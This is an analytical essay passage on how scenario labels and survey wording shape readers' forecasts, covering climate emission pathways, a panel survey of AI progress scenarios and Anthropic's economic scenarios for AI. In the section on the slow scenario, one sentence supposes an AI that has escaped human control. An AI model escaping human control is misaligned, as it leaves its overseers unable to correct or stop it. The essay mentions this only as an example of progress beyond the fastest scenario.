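Ho and colleagues wanted to know what experts believed about carbon dioxide emissions in 2100. Asking for percentages directly would have risked partition dependence, so they asked for comparisons. They divided the range of emissions into six intervals and showed experts two at a time. For each of the 15 possible pairs, the expert moved a slider to show how much more likely one interval was than the other.

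Ratios like these determine the probabilities. Suppose there were only three intervals, and an expert judged the first twice as likely as the second and the second three times as likely as the third. The probabilities would then be in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1, or 60, 30 and 10 percent. Six probabilities can be calculated from fewer than fifteen comparisons, so the researchers could use the extra ones to check whether each expert's answers were consistent. The experts then saw the resulting probabilities and could change them, but few changed them much.

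In the first study, 38 experts assumed that current trends would continue, with mild climate policies at best. Half of them put their median estimate above 54 billion tonnes a year and half below. They disagreed widely, but most of them clearly did not consider the six intervals equally likely. Some other experts refused to answer because they objected to attaching probabilities to scenarios at all.

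Ho and colleagues gave different experts intervals of different widths and found no statistically reliable difference in the median estimates. This is encouraging, but with only about 13 experts per version, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

Two smaller studies asked each expert to judge both the same baseline and "a realistic trajectory" given the state of climate policy, including the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty on limiting warming. Seven of 10 experts in one study and 16 of 18 in the other gave a lower median for the realistic trajectory. In the first study, the typical medians were 57 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for the realistic trajectory and 71 billion for the baseline. The two questions assumed different policies, so the wording alone did not cause the gap. Still, a reader who took the baseline to be realistic would have expected more carbon dioxide than most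 of these experts did.

### How the highest pathway became "business as usual"

In 2011 climate researchers began using four new pathways: RCP2.6, RCP4.5, RCP6.0 and RCP8.5. The numbers are the heating from greenhouse gases by 2100, in watts per square metre. For RCP8.5, the highest, the IPCC's best estimate was 4.3°C of warming by the end of the century. According to McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, RCP8.5's developers meant it to represent roughly the 90th percentile of published baseline scenarios, which they defined as those without any climate policy.

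Some research papers then called RCP8.5 "business as usual", which suggested that it would happen if society took no action on climate. But it was near the top even among the no-policy scenarios, so someone certain that governments would do nothing still had no reason to expect it. Skeptical Science likewise describes RCP8.5 as a worst case even for a world that did nothing. Detlef van Vuuren, who has led much of the work on emissions scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that it has "never been a likely outcome".

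The term "baseline" added to the confusion. Ho and colleagues quote a 2018 IPCC definition in which a baseline scenario includes the climate policies that governments have already adopted or planned. The IPCC adds that people often use the term interchangeably with "no policy scenario". The two meanings were once nearly the same, but they diverged as countries adopted climate policies. PCIC's *Should the RCP 8.5 Emissions Scenario Represent "Business as Usual"?* (2021) takes "business as usual" to mean current policies without much further action, a description that fits RCP8.5 poorly.

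The name seemed more reasonable in 2011 than it does now. Over the previous decade, global carbon dioxide emissions had risen by 30 percent and coal use by nearly 50 percent, and emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s. Growth then slowed, and over the past decade emissions have been closer to RCP4.5. In 2017 two researchers pointed out that the pathway needed a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, which they called "exceptionally unlikely". Only three of Ho and colleagues' 66 experts had a baseline median within the range of SSP5, the pathway behind RCP8.5's successor, and none had a higher one. (An expert with a lower median could still have given such emissions a substantial probability.)

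Many readers took the top pathway, RCP8.5, as the expected one, although they would have settled on RCP4.5 or RCP6.0 if they had simply favoured the middle of the set. The nickname "business as usual" probably contributed, but recent emissions also gave readers reason to expect the top pathway, much as the latest sales figures influenced the students forecasting demand for phones.

### Did the name mislead policy?

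*RCP8.5*, from the American advocacy group CEI, argues that the pathway was the basis for tens of thousands of studies and "misinformed" many costly regulations. A May 2025 White House executive order made a similar complaint, citing federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of presenting science misleadingly.

The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt has defended the use of RCP8.5 but not its nickname, "business as usual". In *BAU wow wow* (2020), a response to a 2020 *Nature* article that called the "business as usual" story misleading, he had no objection to dropping the term but thought the change "not very substantive". His later RealClimate post, *Scenarios, schmenarios* (2026), explains that researchers can use a very high pathway to look for tipping points, that its strong warming makes effects easier to distinguish from natural variation, and that it can compensate for models that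 respond too weakly. When researchers ran ice-sheet models with RCP8.5, none of them simulated Greenland melting as fast as it actually was.

Schmidt also acknowledges that consultants and banks have misused the projections by treating them as predictions, and that people planning for climate change have often assumed that a particular pathway was the most likely one.

Both sides therefore accept that some users misread the scenarios, but they disagree about how much harm this did. Counting the studies that used RCP8.5 can't settle the question, because the count includes legitimate research on high warming. A regulation that failed its cost-benefit test once analysts replaced RCP8.5 with a lower pathway would be better evidence, but it would show only the effect of choosing the scenario. To show that the name "business as usual" caused the harm, one would have to find officials who chose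 RCP8.5 because they thought it was the expected course.

### A pathway called "Middle of the road"

From 2017, climate researchers also used the shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs), five stories about population, economic growth and technology. The second, SSP2, is called "Middle of the road", a name that describes its position among the pathways but can easily sound like a forecast.

Some evidence suggests that researchers used the middle-of-the-road pathway, SSP2, as the default. Ho and colleagues write that people generally understand a baseline to be this pathway, and they quote two papers as examples. One describes a "middle of the road pathway, where current trends propagate towards the future", and the other refers to a "middle of the road SSP2 scenario". But "baseline" may mean only a reference case here, so these papers don't show that anyone thought SSP2 was the most probable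 future. Schmidt's remark doesn't settle this either, because he doesn't name the pathways that planners took as most likely.

Only 14 of the 66 experts had a median for 2100 emissions within SSP2's baseline range of 64 to 75 billion tonnes a year. The median across all 66 was about 58 billion. A reader who took SSP2 as the forecast would have expected somewhat higher emissions than the typical expert did, so in this case favouring the middle pathway would not have made the future look milder.

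The name "middle of the road" also describes society rather than emissions. In the newest set of climate scenarios, modellers used SSP2, the pathway with that name, for one future in which climate policy stays as it is and another in which carbon dioxide emissions fall to net zero by 2100, when people remove as much as they emit.

### Seven plain names

Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues published that newest set in April 2026, in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They proposed seven scenarios, named after their emissions, to replace the old set in the next round of climate modelling, which will inform the next IPCC assessment. They judged the emissions in RCP8.5's successor "implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emission trends. They also found that many of the lowest old pathways no longer matched what had happened.

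| Scenario | Main assumption |
|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy, and emissions are as high as is plausible |
| High-to-Low | Emissions follow a similar path until mid-century, then fall rapidly to net zero carbon dioxide by 2100 |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 |
| Medium-to-Low | Emissions follow Medium until 2040, then fall gradually to net zero carbon dioxide by 2100 |
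| Low | Emissions fall fast enough that warming is likely to stay below 2°C |
| Very Low | Warming exceeds 1.5°C by as little as is plausible and returns to it by 2100 |
| Low-to-Negative | Warming exceeds 1.5°C by more, then returns to it by 2100 |

Van Vuuren and colleagues call a scenario plausible if its likelihood is more than negligible. They give no probabilities, because estimating them takes subjective judgments that researchers don't widely share, but they expect people to consider the scenarios at the two ends less likely than those between. They state that the High scenario is not "business as usual" and that readers should not consider the Medium scenario "most likely".

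Readers may find the second instruction hard to follow. Van Vuuren told McSweeney and colleagues that the world is heading for 2.5 to 3°C of warming, and Hausfather (2026) reports in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that Medium reaches 2.9°C in 2100. A reader could reasonably conclude that Medium is close to the forecast. But Medium leaves out government promises not yet backed by policy, so a reader who expects further policies should expect less warming than Medium projects.

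Medium is also closer to the hottest scenario than to the coolest. Hausfather gives a range of 1.6 to 3.3°C for the seven scenarios in 2100, with a midpoint of about 2.5°C. Medium is at 2.9°C, so a reader who took the name to mean "average" would underestimate the warming it describes.

Medium could also lead to extreme warming, because the climate may respond more strongly to emissions than scientists expect. Hausfather gives Medium a one-in-four chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150. According to IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, warming could pass 4°C by 2100 under High. The scenario names describe emissions, so a reader who discounts High as extreme has not ruled out extreme warming.

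### What politicians and newspapers made of it

On May 16, 2026, President Donald Trump posted that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its RCP8.5 projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The IPCC had not admitted this, and it does not produce the scenarios. McSweeney and colleagues quote *The Australian*'s claim that scientists had "quietly scrapped the apocalyptic forecasts", which treats a scenario as a forecast. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Scientists now say this worst-case climate scenario is 'implausible'* (2026) reported that some people on the right took the change to mean that global warming was not a significant threat.

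Scientists replied that researchers revise these scenarios regularly and had planned this revision for years. "These scenarios are not prediction machines," van Vuuren told The New Republic. After climate talks failed later in the year, Trump said that a UN group had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" earlier climate science. Yandell (2026), in *Trump Incorrectly Claims 'Extreme' Climate Science Was 'Debunked'*, found that this had not happened and that Trump was probably distorting the new scenarios again.

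Trump had opposed climate policy long before, so his reading is weak evidence of how scenario names affect open-minded people. But the episode does show a drawback of letting people mistake a worst case for the expected course. When scientists retire the scenario, opponents can present a routine update as a failed prediction.

Scientists also disagreed about why the old pathway had become implausible. Chris Smith, one of the new set's designers, told McSweeney and colleagues that it had been a possible future in 2010 and that the world had since "bent the curve" on emissions. King (2026), in *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario*, also credits climate action. Others think it was never particularly plausible. If Smith and King are right, the fact that the pathway didn't come true is poor evidence that it was unlikely when its authors wrote it, since warnings can lead people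 to act.

Some critics also doubt the new top scenario, High. AEI, an American think tank, quotes a climate scientist who reviewed the proposal and found the scenario's upward bend in emissions "hard to justify".

### "Unlikely" and "a small probability"

The IPCC recommends the word "unlikely" for outcomes, including extreme ones, with a probability below 33 percent. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) compared this word with phrases such as "a small probability" in eight experiments with 4,150 participants.

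The first two experiments randomly assigned British adults to different probability phrases. Participants translated their phrase into a percentage, then used the phrase in other tasks. In one task, they looked at a graph of projected sea-level rise and chose an amount to complete a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the sea level will rise by…". In another, they imagined a scientist in a televised discussion using the phrase about a temperature rise of 3°C, and judged whether that scientist agreed with the others.

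| Phrase | Average probability it conveyed | Chose a sea-level rise outside the projected range | Thought the scientist disagreed with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: "unlikely" | 19% | 61% | 53% |
| Experiment 1: "a small probability" | 15% | 21% | 26% |
| Experiment 2: "unlikely" | 24% | 60% | 48% |
| Experiment 2: "a small possibility" | 19% | 11% | 22% |

"Unlikely" conveyed a slightly higher probability than the other phrases, yet people associated it with more extreme outcomes. In the second experiment, most of those who read "unlikely" chose a rise that none of the models on the graph had produced. Participants who answered every question about the graph correctly did this just as often as the rest, so misreading the graph does not explain the result.

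A later experiment used statements from the IPCC about warming of 3°C. Its 802 participants estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree. The average was 42 when the statement described this warming as "unlikely", 59 for "a small probability" and 62 for "a 10–33% probability". It was 40 when the statement was reversed, so that warming was "likely" not to reach 3°C.

The effect on worry is less clear. In that experiment, people were about equally concerned whichever of the four wordings they read. In another, with 873 participants, people were more concerned after reading "a small probability" than after reading "unlikely". The wording also had no reliable effect on perceived agreement when the projected warming came from a high-emissions scenario. Juanchich and colleagues think phrasing matters less when a projection goes beyond what people already expect.

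A severe AI scenario probably goes beyond what many readers expect, so calling it "unlikely" might do little to change how much they think experts agree. The scenario also describes its outcome in detail, which leaves readers less room to imagine something more extreme. The experiments show that two phrases can convey nearly the same probability and still leave people with different ideas of the outcome and of the science behind it. However, they tested phrases attached to single projections, so they don't show how readers would divide probability among several scenarios.

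### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Researchers may disagree about whether the world will burn as much coal as a high-emissions pathway assumes, but they can use physical models to estimate how much warming those emissions would cause and how uncertain that estimate is. People who write AI scenarios have no comparably tested model for estimating how many job losses or accidents would follow from investment in computing. They have to judge both what people will do and what would result, so readers have little besides a severe scenario's name and story to judge it by.

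The High and Low climate scenarios also differ largely because of what governments do, and governments are among their readers. The chance of High therefore depends partly on what its readers decide, which gives climate scientists a reason to withhold probabilities. Many AI authors lack this reason, though IPPR has it for its scenarios for British jobs. The German projections of AI capability differ only in how fast the technology improves. Most readers can do little about that, so a probability is more useful to them.

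Climate scientists can also compare emissions with each pathway every year, and they had decades before 2100 to correct "business as usual". The German projections cover 36 months, which leaves much less time to notice that a name has misled people.

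## The expert survey on slow, moderate and rapid AI progress

Climate scientists have mostly declined to say how likely their scenarios are. The Forecasting Research Institute, by contrast, asked AI experts to divide 100 percent among three scenarios for 2030, which it called slow, moderate and rapid progress. The moderate scenario got about half. The experts may have favoured it because it was the middle option, or because they believed moderate progress was the most likely.

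### The panel and its question

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year series of monthly surveys that began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part.

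The first survey's descriptions of the three scenarios filled most of three and a half pages. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) later used the same scenarios and summarized what AI can do in each.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Runs laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells | Shortens years of research to months or even days |
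| Freelance software jobs | Can do half of those that take a person a day | Can do almost all of those that take a person five days | Outperforms all freelance software engineers |
| Household robots | Can unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as quickly as people | Can help in any home in the world |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more. The instructions said that progress might be slow in some areas and rapid in others, and told respondents to choose the scenario that matched best overall.

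Experts predicted, for the end of 2030, "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress "as best matching the general level of AI progress". They were not asked how likely each scenario was. On average, they predicted that 28 percent would choose slow and 23 percent rapid, which leaves 49 percent for moderate.

### Was the slowest scenario too fast?

Four days after the report came out in November 2025, Bouchard objected that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress. She called it "either nearly AGI or AGI outright" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). The survey had no scenario in which AI stagnated or improved only modestly, and she thought this could anchor the answers. She would have included a lowest scenario with very little progress towards more general AI.

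She later estimated that AI had well under a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the slow scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030. She also guessed that most experts would call the scenario unlikely if they saw it by itself.

Her most specific evidence concerned robots. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a reliable, general household robot in mid-2032, and a Morgan Stanley analyst known for his optimism thought a humanoid robot for household chores was about a decade away. But the robots in the slow scenario are less capable than those in either forecast. They make coffee and handle dishwashers in some homes, more slowly than most people, and need a consistent environment and occasional human help. Such robots could arrive years before a general household robot.

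Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, and Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute that year, both replied that panelists only had to judge which scenario would match best. The slow scenario would still be the closest match if AI stagnated, so panelists who expected stagnation could count it as slow. Tereick added that other questions in the survey allowed for very little progress. If the three scenarios had badly distorted answers to the scenario question, he would expect answers to the other questions either to conflict with them or to be similarly distorted.

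Murphy said the question was not designed to capture extreme possibilities, and that adding more scenarios would have made the survey more tiring and the answers worse. Some panelists had raised the opposite objection, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

The answer options could still bias panelists, even though the wording "best matching" gives every outcome a place. A panelist may understand that "slow" includes stagnation and still infer from the range of scenarios that the institute considers stagnation unusual. People have similarly inferred how much television viewing is normal from the answer options on a survey scale. Measuring such a bias would require a second version of the question. Tereick conceded that an option for progress slower than all three scenarios might have helped.

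Another commenter, Toby Crisford, argued that calling a scenario "slow" and placing it at the end of the range would influence how people judged the AI they already had. He suggested replacing the slow scenario with one of no significant improvement since 2025. Murphy replied that the institute had tested versions with a section on current capabilities, but that longer surveys also had drawbacks.

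People interpreted the same description differently. Bouchard saw something close to AGI, while Murphy and colleagues originally summarized it as progress that would "plateau at close-to-current levels". Two panelists could both have answered 28 percent while picturing very different futures.

### Why a share of votes is not a probability

The institute first reported the averages as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress and a 28 percent chance of slow progress. But panelists had predicted how their colleagues would vote rather than how likely each scenario was. Bouchard illustrated the problem with the example of predicting what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a volcano has erupted. They will know by then, so the percentage will be close to either 0 or 100, even if an eruption is about as likely as not.

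The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the mathematics. A simpler example, with invented figures, shows the difference. A panelist thinks there is a 20 percent chance of rapid progress. Whichever scenario comes true, the panelist expects 80 percent of the panel to recognize it and 10 percent to choose each of the others. The expected vote for rapid is then:

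0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 10 = 24 percent

This panelist could reasonably give any of three answers. The expected vote, 24 percent, is the best answer under the institute's scoring rule because the rule penalizes squared error. The most likely vote is 10 percent, since progress will probably not be rapid. If the panelist misread the question as asking for a probability, the answer would be 20 percent. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said he had misread it this way.

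If a panelist thinks everyone will recognize the right scenario, the share of votes they expect each scenario to get equals the probability they assign to it. Otherwise, mistaken votes usually raise the figure for an unlikely scenario and lower it for a likely one. If every panelist had expected the voting errors in this example, the published averages of 28, 49 and 23 percent would correspond to probabilities of about 26, 56 and 19 percent. The wording may therefore have made the middle scenario look less likely than panelists thought it was.

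The institute asked experts to predict the panel's votes so that it could score the predictions even if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger of the institute also argued that the question is useful when an expert is stubborn, because someone who will always say that progress is rapid can still predict what everyone else will say. titotal accepted that scoring was useful but recommended asking for the probability directly, then asking separately about the panel.

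By early December the institute had corrected its report and online announcement. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the new wording, in which the average expert thinks that 23 percent of panelists "will say the world most closely mirrors a rapid AI progress scenario". Karger thought the error had no large effect on the report's findings, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the rest of the survey. But we can't tell from the correction how each panelist understood the question, so the 23 percent probably combines predicted votes with probabilities.

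### The same scenarios with probabilities

In their March 2026 paper, Karger and colleagues asked people directly for the probability of each scenario. On average, economists assigned 39 percent to the slow scenario, 47 percent to the moderate one and 14 percent to the rapid one.

These economists were less confident of rapid progress than the LEAP experts had been, but the surveys differed in who answered as well as in wording. The LEAP averages included computer scientists and AI company staff, among others. In February 2026, the LEAP panel answered a shortened version of the economic survey, which allows a closer comparison. The table gives the median answers, which need not add up to 100.

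| Group and survey | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, economic survey | 39.9% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| Economists, LEAP | 25.0% | 50.0% | 20.0% |
| All experts, economic survey | 30.0% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| All experts, LEAP | 23.7% | 50.2% | 20.0% |
| Superforecasters, economic survey | 40.5% | 46.0% | 10.0% |
| Superforecasters, LEAP | 26.0% | 54.0% | 15.0% |
| General public, economic survey | 30.0% | 45.0% | 19.0% |
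| General public, LEAP | 28.0% | 49.0% | 20.0% |

The median LEAP economist gave rapid progress twice the probability that the median economist in the other survey did. The vote question of 2025 can't explain this gap, because both groups were now answering versions of the same survey. But LEAP had recruited leading economists of AI, while the other survey also included specialists in growth and well-known economists from other fields. LEAP also collected its answers between February 9 and March 2, while the other survey had been running since October, so some participants in the other survey had seen less of the recent progress in AI.

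The exact probabilities assigned to the three scenarios make little difference to forecasts of economic growth. The median economist in the economic survey expected annual growth in 2050 of 2.0 percent after slow AI progress, 2.8 percent after moderate progress and 3.5 percent after rapid progress. The average of these forecasts, weighted by the economists' average probabilities, is about 2.6 percent. Moving ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress raises it only to about 2.7 percent.

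The three growth forecasts are close together, unlike the losses in the first section's invented example, where a ten-point change halved the expected loss. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect it, rather than about how fast AI would improve. Growth is a poor measure of the worst outcomes, though, and a small chance of catastrophe could matter far more than a percentage point of growth.

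### Belief or position?

The median share given to moderate progress was steady, ranging only from 45 to 54 percent in the table. The medians for slow progress range from 23.7 to 40.5 percent, and those for rapid progress from 10 to 20 percent. The two groups of economists disagreed about the outer scenarios but both gave the middle one 50 percent. Individual answers varied much more. In the economic survey, the middle half of economists gave moderate progress between 30 and about 63 percent.

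This pattern, including the round figure of 50 percent, fits two explanations. People may have been drawn to the middle scenario, giving it about half the probability and then dividing the rest according to their views on AI. Or most people may have thought moderate progress was most likely and disagreed mainly about whether any surprise would be towards slower or faster progress.

A bias towards equal shares would pull each scenario towards a third, so it can't explain why panelists gave moderate progress more than that. If they had this bias, their private estimates for moderate progress were even higher than the ones they reported.

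The instruction to choose the best overall match may also have led more respondents to choose the moderate scenario. Someone might expect AI to do research as in the rapid scenario but robots to remain as clumsy as in the slow one. That person could reasonably choose moderate, although hardly any capability would match its description. The moderate responses therefore include some forecasts of uneven progress as well as forecasts of medium progress in everything.

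Both surveys kept the moderate scenario in the middle under the same name, so asking for probabilities instead of votes doesn't show whether people favored it because they believed it or because of its position. Researchers could test this by removing the rapid scenario, adding one in which AI stagnates, and asking a new group for the best match. Moderate would then be the fastest scenario, so people who expected rapid progress should choose it as the closest match. Based on the LEAP experts' answers, its share should rise from about 50 percent to about 70. If its share fell instead, and the slow scenario, now in the middle, got half, position would be the likelier explanation. Giving some groups the scenarios without names would also test the effect of the labels.

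As of early December 2026, the institute does not seem to have published the results of the framing tests Murphy mentioned a year earlier.

Its later surveys offer other evidence. In the eighth, which ran in April and May 2026, people divided probability among levels of the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which compares AI's impact by 2040 with that of earlier technologies. Level 7 is comparable to credit cards, level 8 to electricity, level 9 to agriculture and level 10 to the rise of humans. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave an average of 35 percent to level 8, 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10.

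These experts did not settle on the middle of a ten-level scale. This may be because familiar examples made the numerical middle unimportant, or because people considered only the upper levels relevant to AI. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that experts choose a middle position regardless of what it describes. They also gave substantial probability to the upper extreme, which supports Murphy's point that the panel could express such views outside the three scenarios.

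Experts who took both the first and eighth surveys raised their average on this scale from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. Since the scale stayed the same, this suggests that people were responding to developments in AI.

The ninth survey covered major risks, including a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes separate questions about such a catastrophe from any source and one directly caused by AI. The tenth survey covered benefits. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes a forecast that life expectancy would increase by ten years in a world of rapid progress. Asking what would happen if progress were rapid lets people examine that future without first deciding how likely it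 is.

### How the slow scenario looks in late 2026

The slow scenario is easier to judge now that there is a year of AI progress to compare with it. In this scenario, AI rarely finds new and workable solutions to difficult problems, and genuine breakthroughs come almost entirely from human-run laboratories. AI exceeded this level in mathematics about four years early. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Laboratory science may be different, since new ideas there still need physical experiments.

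The software requirement is that AI can complete about half of the freelance jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In May 2026 the research group METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks that take people about three hours with 80 percent success. It should therefore be able to complete half of considerably longer tasks, and models have improved since. AI has probably reached the required level, although real clients' instructions can be less clear than those in a test.

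In the slow scenario, AI also writes respectable short stories, makes three-minute songs as good as a major label's, resolves most customer complaints, drafts emails and books a family holiday. In November 2025 Tereick thought most of the scenario was already close to what AI could do, and another year of progress has strengthened his case. The reliability condition makes some of these items harder to judge. An assistant that usually books the right hotel still fails this condition if a travel agent would make fewer mistakes.

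Household robots are the least certain part of the scenario. The modest robots it describes may not be far away, but progress in mathematics and software is weak evidence of how well a machine can handle a wet plate. The scenario requires only that no self-driving car can yet drive everywhere without human help, so this part can't have made the scenario too ambitious.

The criticism that the institute set its lowest scenario too high looks weak for work done on a computer. Bouchard's estimate of less than 1 in 1,000 covered the whole description, including robots, but much of that description came true long before 2030. Panelists who said in 2025 that AI had already reached the scenario were more accurate, though somewhat early.

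This doesn't settle whether the scenario anchored anyone, because a starting point can influence people's answers and still be accurate. But if it did make panelists expect faster progress, they still expected too little, at least in mathematics. The median expert predicted that AI would score 75 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by 2030. Todd, who is on the panel, reports a score of 94 percent by September 2026.

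The top of the range may now be the larger problem. Because panelists choose the "best matching" scenario, progress well beyond the rapid scenario would still count as rapid, just as stagnation would count as slow. In 2030, a panelist could vote for "rapid" because AI writes prize-winning novels or because it has escaped human control, and both votes would count the same.

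## Anthropic's modest, substantial and extreme economic scenarios

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published three scenarios for the US economy in 2030: modest, substantial and extreme change. Unlike the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, they came without probabilities. But Anthropic had also surveyed the public, and the median answers matched the middle scenario. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) explains the model behind the scenarios. Anton Korinek also wrote the 2023 set whose middle scenario he called the "baseline".

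### From tasks to growth and jobs

In the model, the economy is a collection of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. AI affects only tasks in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ about 62 percent of workers.

The gain in productivity depends on how many tasks AI can affect, how much of that work people actually do with AI, and how much more productive AI makes it. In the substantial scenario, AI affects 30 percent of the economy's tasks, people use it for 40 percent of that work, and the gain is 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, or about 57 percent. Labour accounts for 60 percent of income, so the gain for the whole economy is roughly:

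0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent

GDP rises by more than this because AI also leads to more investment in machines and computing power. In the substantial scenario, the economy has 13.8 percent more capital than it would without AI, and GDP is 8.3 percent higher.

Wages depend partly on whether AI helps workers or replaces them. AI creates some new tasks for people, but when it replaces workers, the income from their tasks goes to the owners of capital, and firms need fewer cognitive workers. Firms would keep more of these workers if wages fell immediately, but wages adjust slowly, so firms lay some off. Many have to change occupation, which takes time, as when a software engineer becomes an electrician. Unemployment rises when workers lose cognitive jobs faster than other occupations hire them.

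### Three sets of assumptions

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
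| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, the model has GDP growing by 2 percent a year, labour receiving 60 percent of income and 3.8 percent of workers unemployed.

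The 15 percent growth in the extreme scenario is the rate in the final year. From mid-2026 to 2030, GDP grows by 40 percent, or about 10 percent a year. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, but the economy is about a third larger than it would be without AI, so workers as a whole earn about the same as they would without it. Cognitive workers' total pay is 31 percent lower, other workers gain nearly as much as cognitive workers lose, and the owners of capital receive almost all the additional income.

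The extreme scenario's figure of nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed depends on how quickly wages adjust, which economists disagree about. If wages adjusted at once, only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed, but cognitive workers' wages would be 42 percent lower than without AI. If wages were very rigid, 24 percent would be unemployed and wages would be slightly higher than without AI.

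The substantial scenario is near the middle on most assumptions, but its results are much closer to the modest scenario's. The midpoint between the modest and extreme GDP gains is 17 percent, about twice the substantial scenario's 8.3 percent. The gap arises because the model multiplies the main assumptions. The product of the number of affected tasks, the use of AI and the logarithmic gain is 0.012 in the modest scenario, 0.054 in the substantial one and 0.24 in the extreme one, increasing about four and a half times at each step. Someone who considered the three scenarios equally likely should expect a GDP gain of about 14 percent and unemployment of 6.8 percent, both well above the middle scenario's figures.

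### Size or likelihood?

"Modest", "substantial" and "extreme" all describe the size of the change. People also use "extreme" for things that hardly ever happen, though the full name, "extreme change", makes it clearer that the word refers to size.

Korinek and colleagues write that the scenarios "are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them". They don't say which of the three is most likely, and they conclude that none can be ruled out today. They intend the scenarios to help readers compare the consequences of different assumptions, so that people who disagree about AI can trace the disagreement to a few measurable quantities.

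They also compare the scenarios with published estimates. The modest scenario is slightly above an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, and the substantial one resembles forecasts that banks and consultancies made in 2023. The extreme one is closer to research on artificial general intelligence and to *AI 2027*. Readers who trust the banks therefore have a reason to favour the middle scenario regardless of its name, although AI has advanced a lot since 2023.

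Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page where people can try their own assumptions in the model, gives further hints about how likely the scenarios are. It calls the milder end of the range "business as usual", the name some climate researchers gave their highest pathway. It also says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. Some economists who read a draft of the paper thought this scenario was better described as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already showed.

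Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. The extreme scenario's 11.9 percent is near the bottom of that range. "Could" is not a probability, but Amodei evidently didn't consider such a rate far-fetched.

Three months before the paper, Anthropic (2026) had also used different labels in a policy framework for the US. It called unemployment of about 5 percent a "baseline economy" and about 10 percent "recession-level disruption", with a third tier for the greatest disruption. The tiers are meant to guide policy responses, while the paper's scenarios also cover growth and wages. By unemployment alone, though, the substantial scenario would belong in the baseline tier, and the extreme scenario, the most severe of the three, would be a little above the middle tier's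 figure.

### The survey behind the middle

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026, before the scenarios came out. It asked them five questions:

- When will AI be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional? The tasks ranged from routine emails to a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.
- For what share of the tasks it can do will people regularly use AI at work?
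- Will AI do the work alone or with people?
- How much time does AI save on a task that suits it?
- How long will someone who loses a job to AI take to find one in a new occupation?

None of the published questions mentions the scenarios or asks for a forecast of GDP or unemployment. Korinek and colleagues used the model to calculate the economic results from each person's answers. The median was a GDP gain of 8.6 percent and unemployment of 4.6 percent, almost the same as in the substantial scenario.

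Respondents did see numerical ranges in the answer options. For the share of tasks, they chose among five, from less than 10 percent to more than 75 percent, and the median, 40 percent, fell in the middle one. In the question about finding a new job, they read that a search normally takes about three months, and the median answer was about eight. People may have drawn conclusions from these figures, as they did from the television scales, but the survey didn't vary the figures, so it can't show this.

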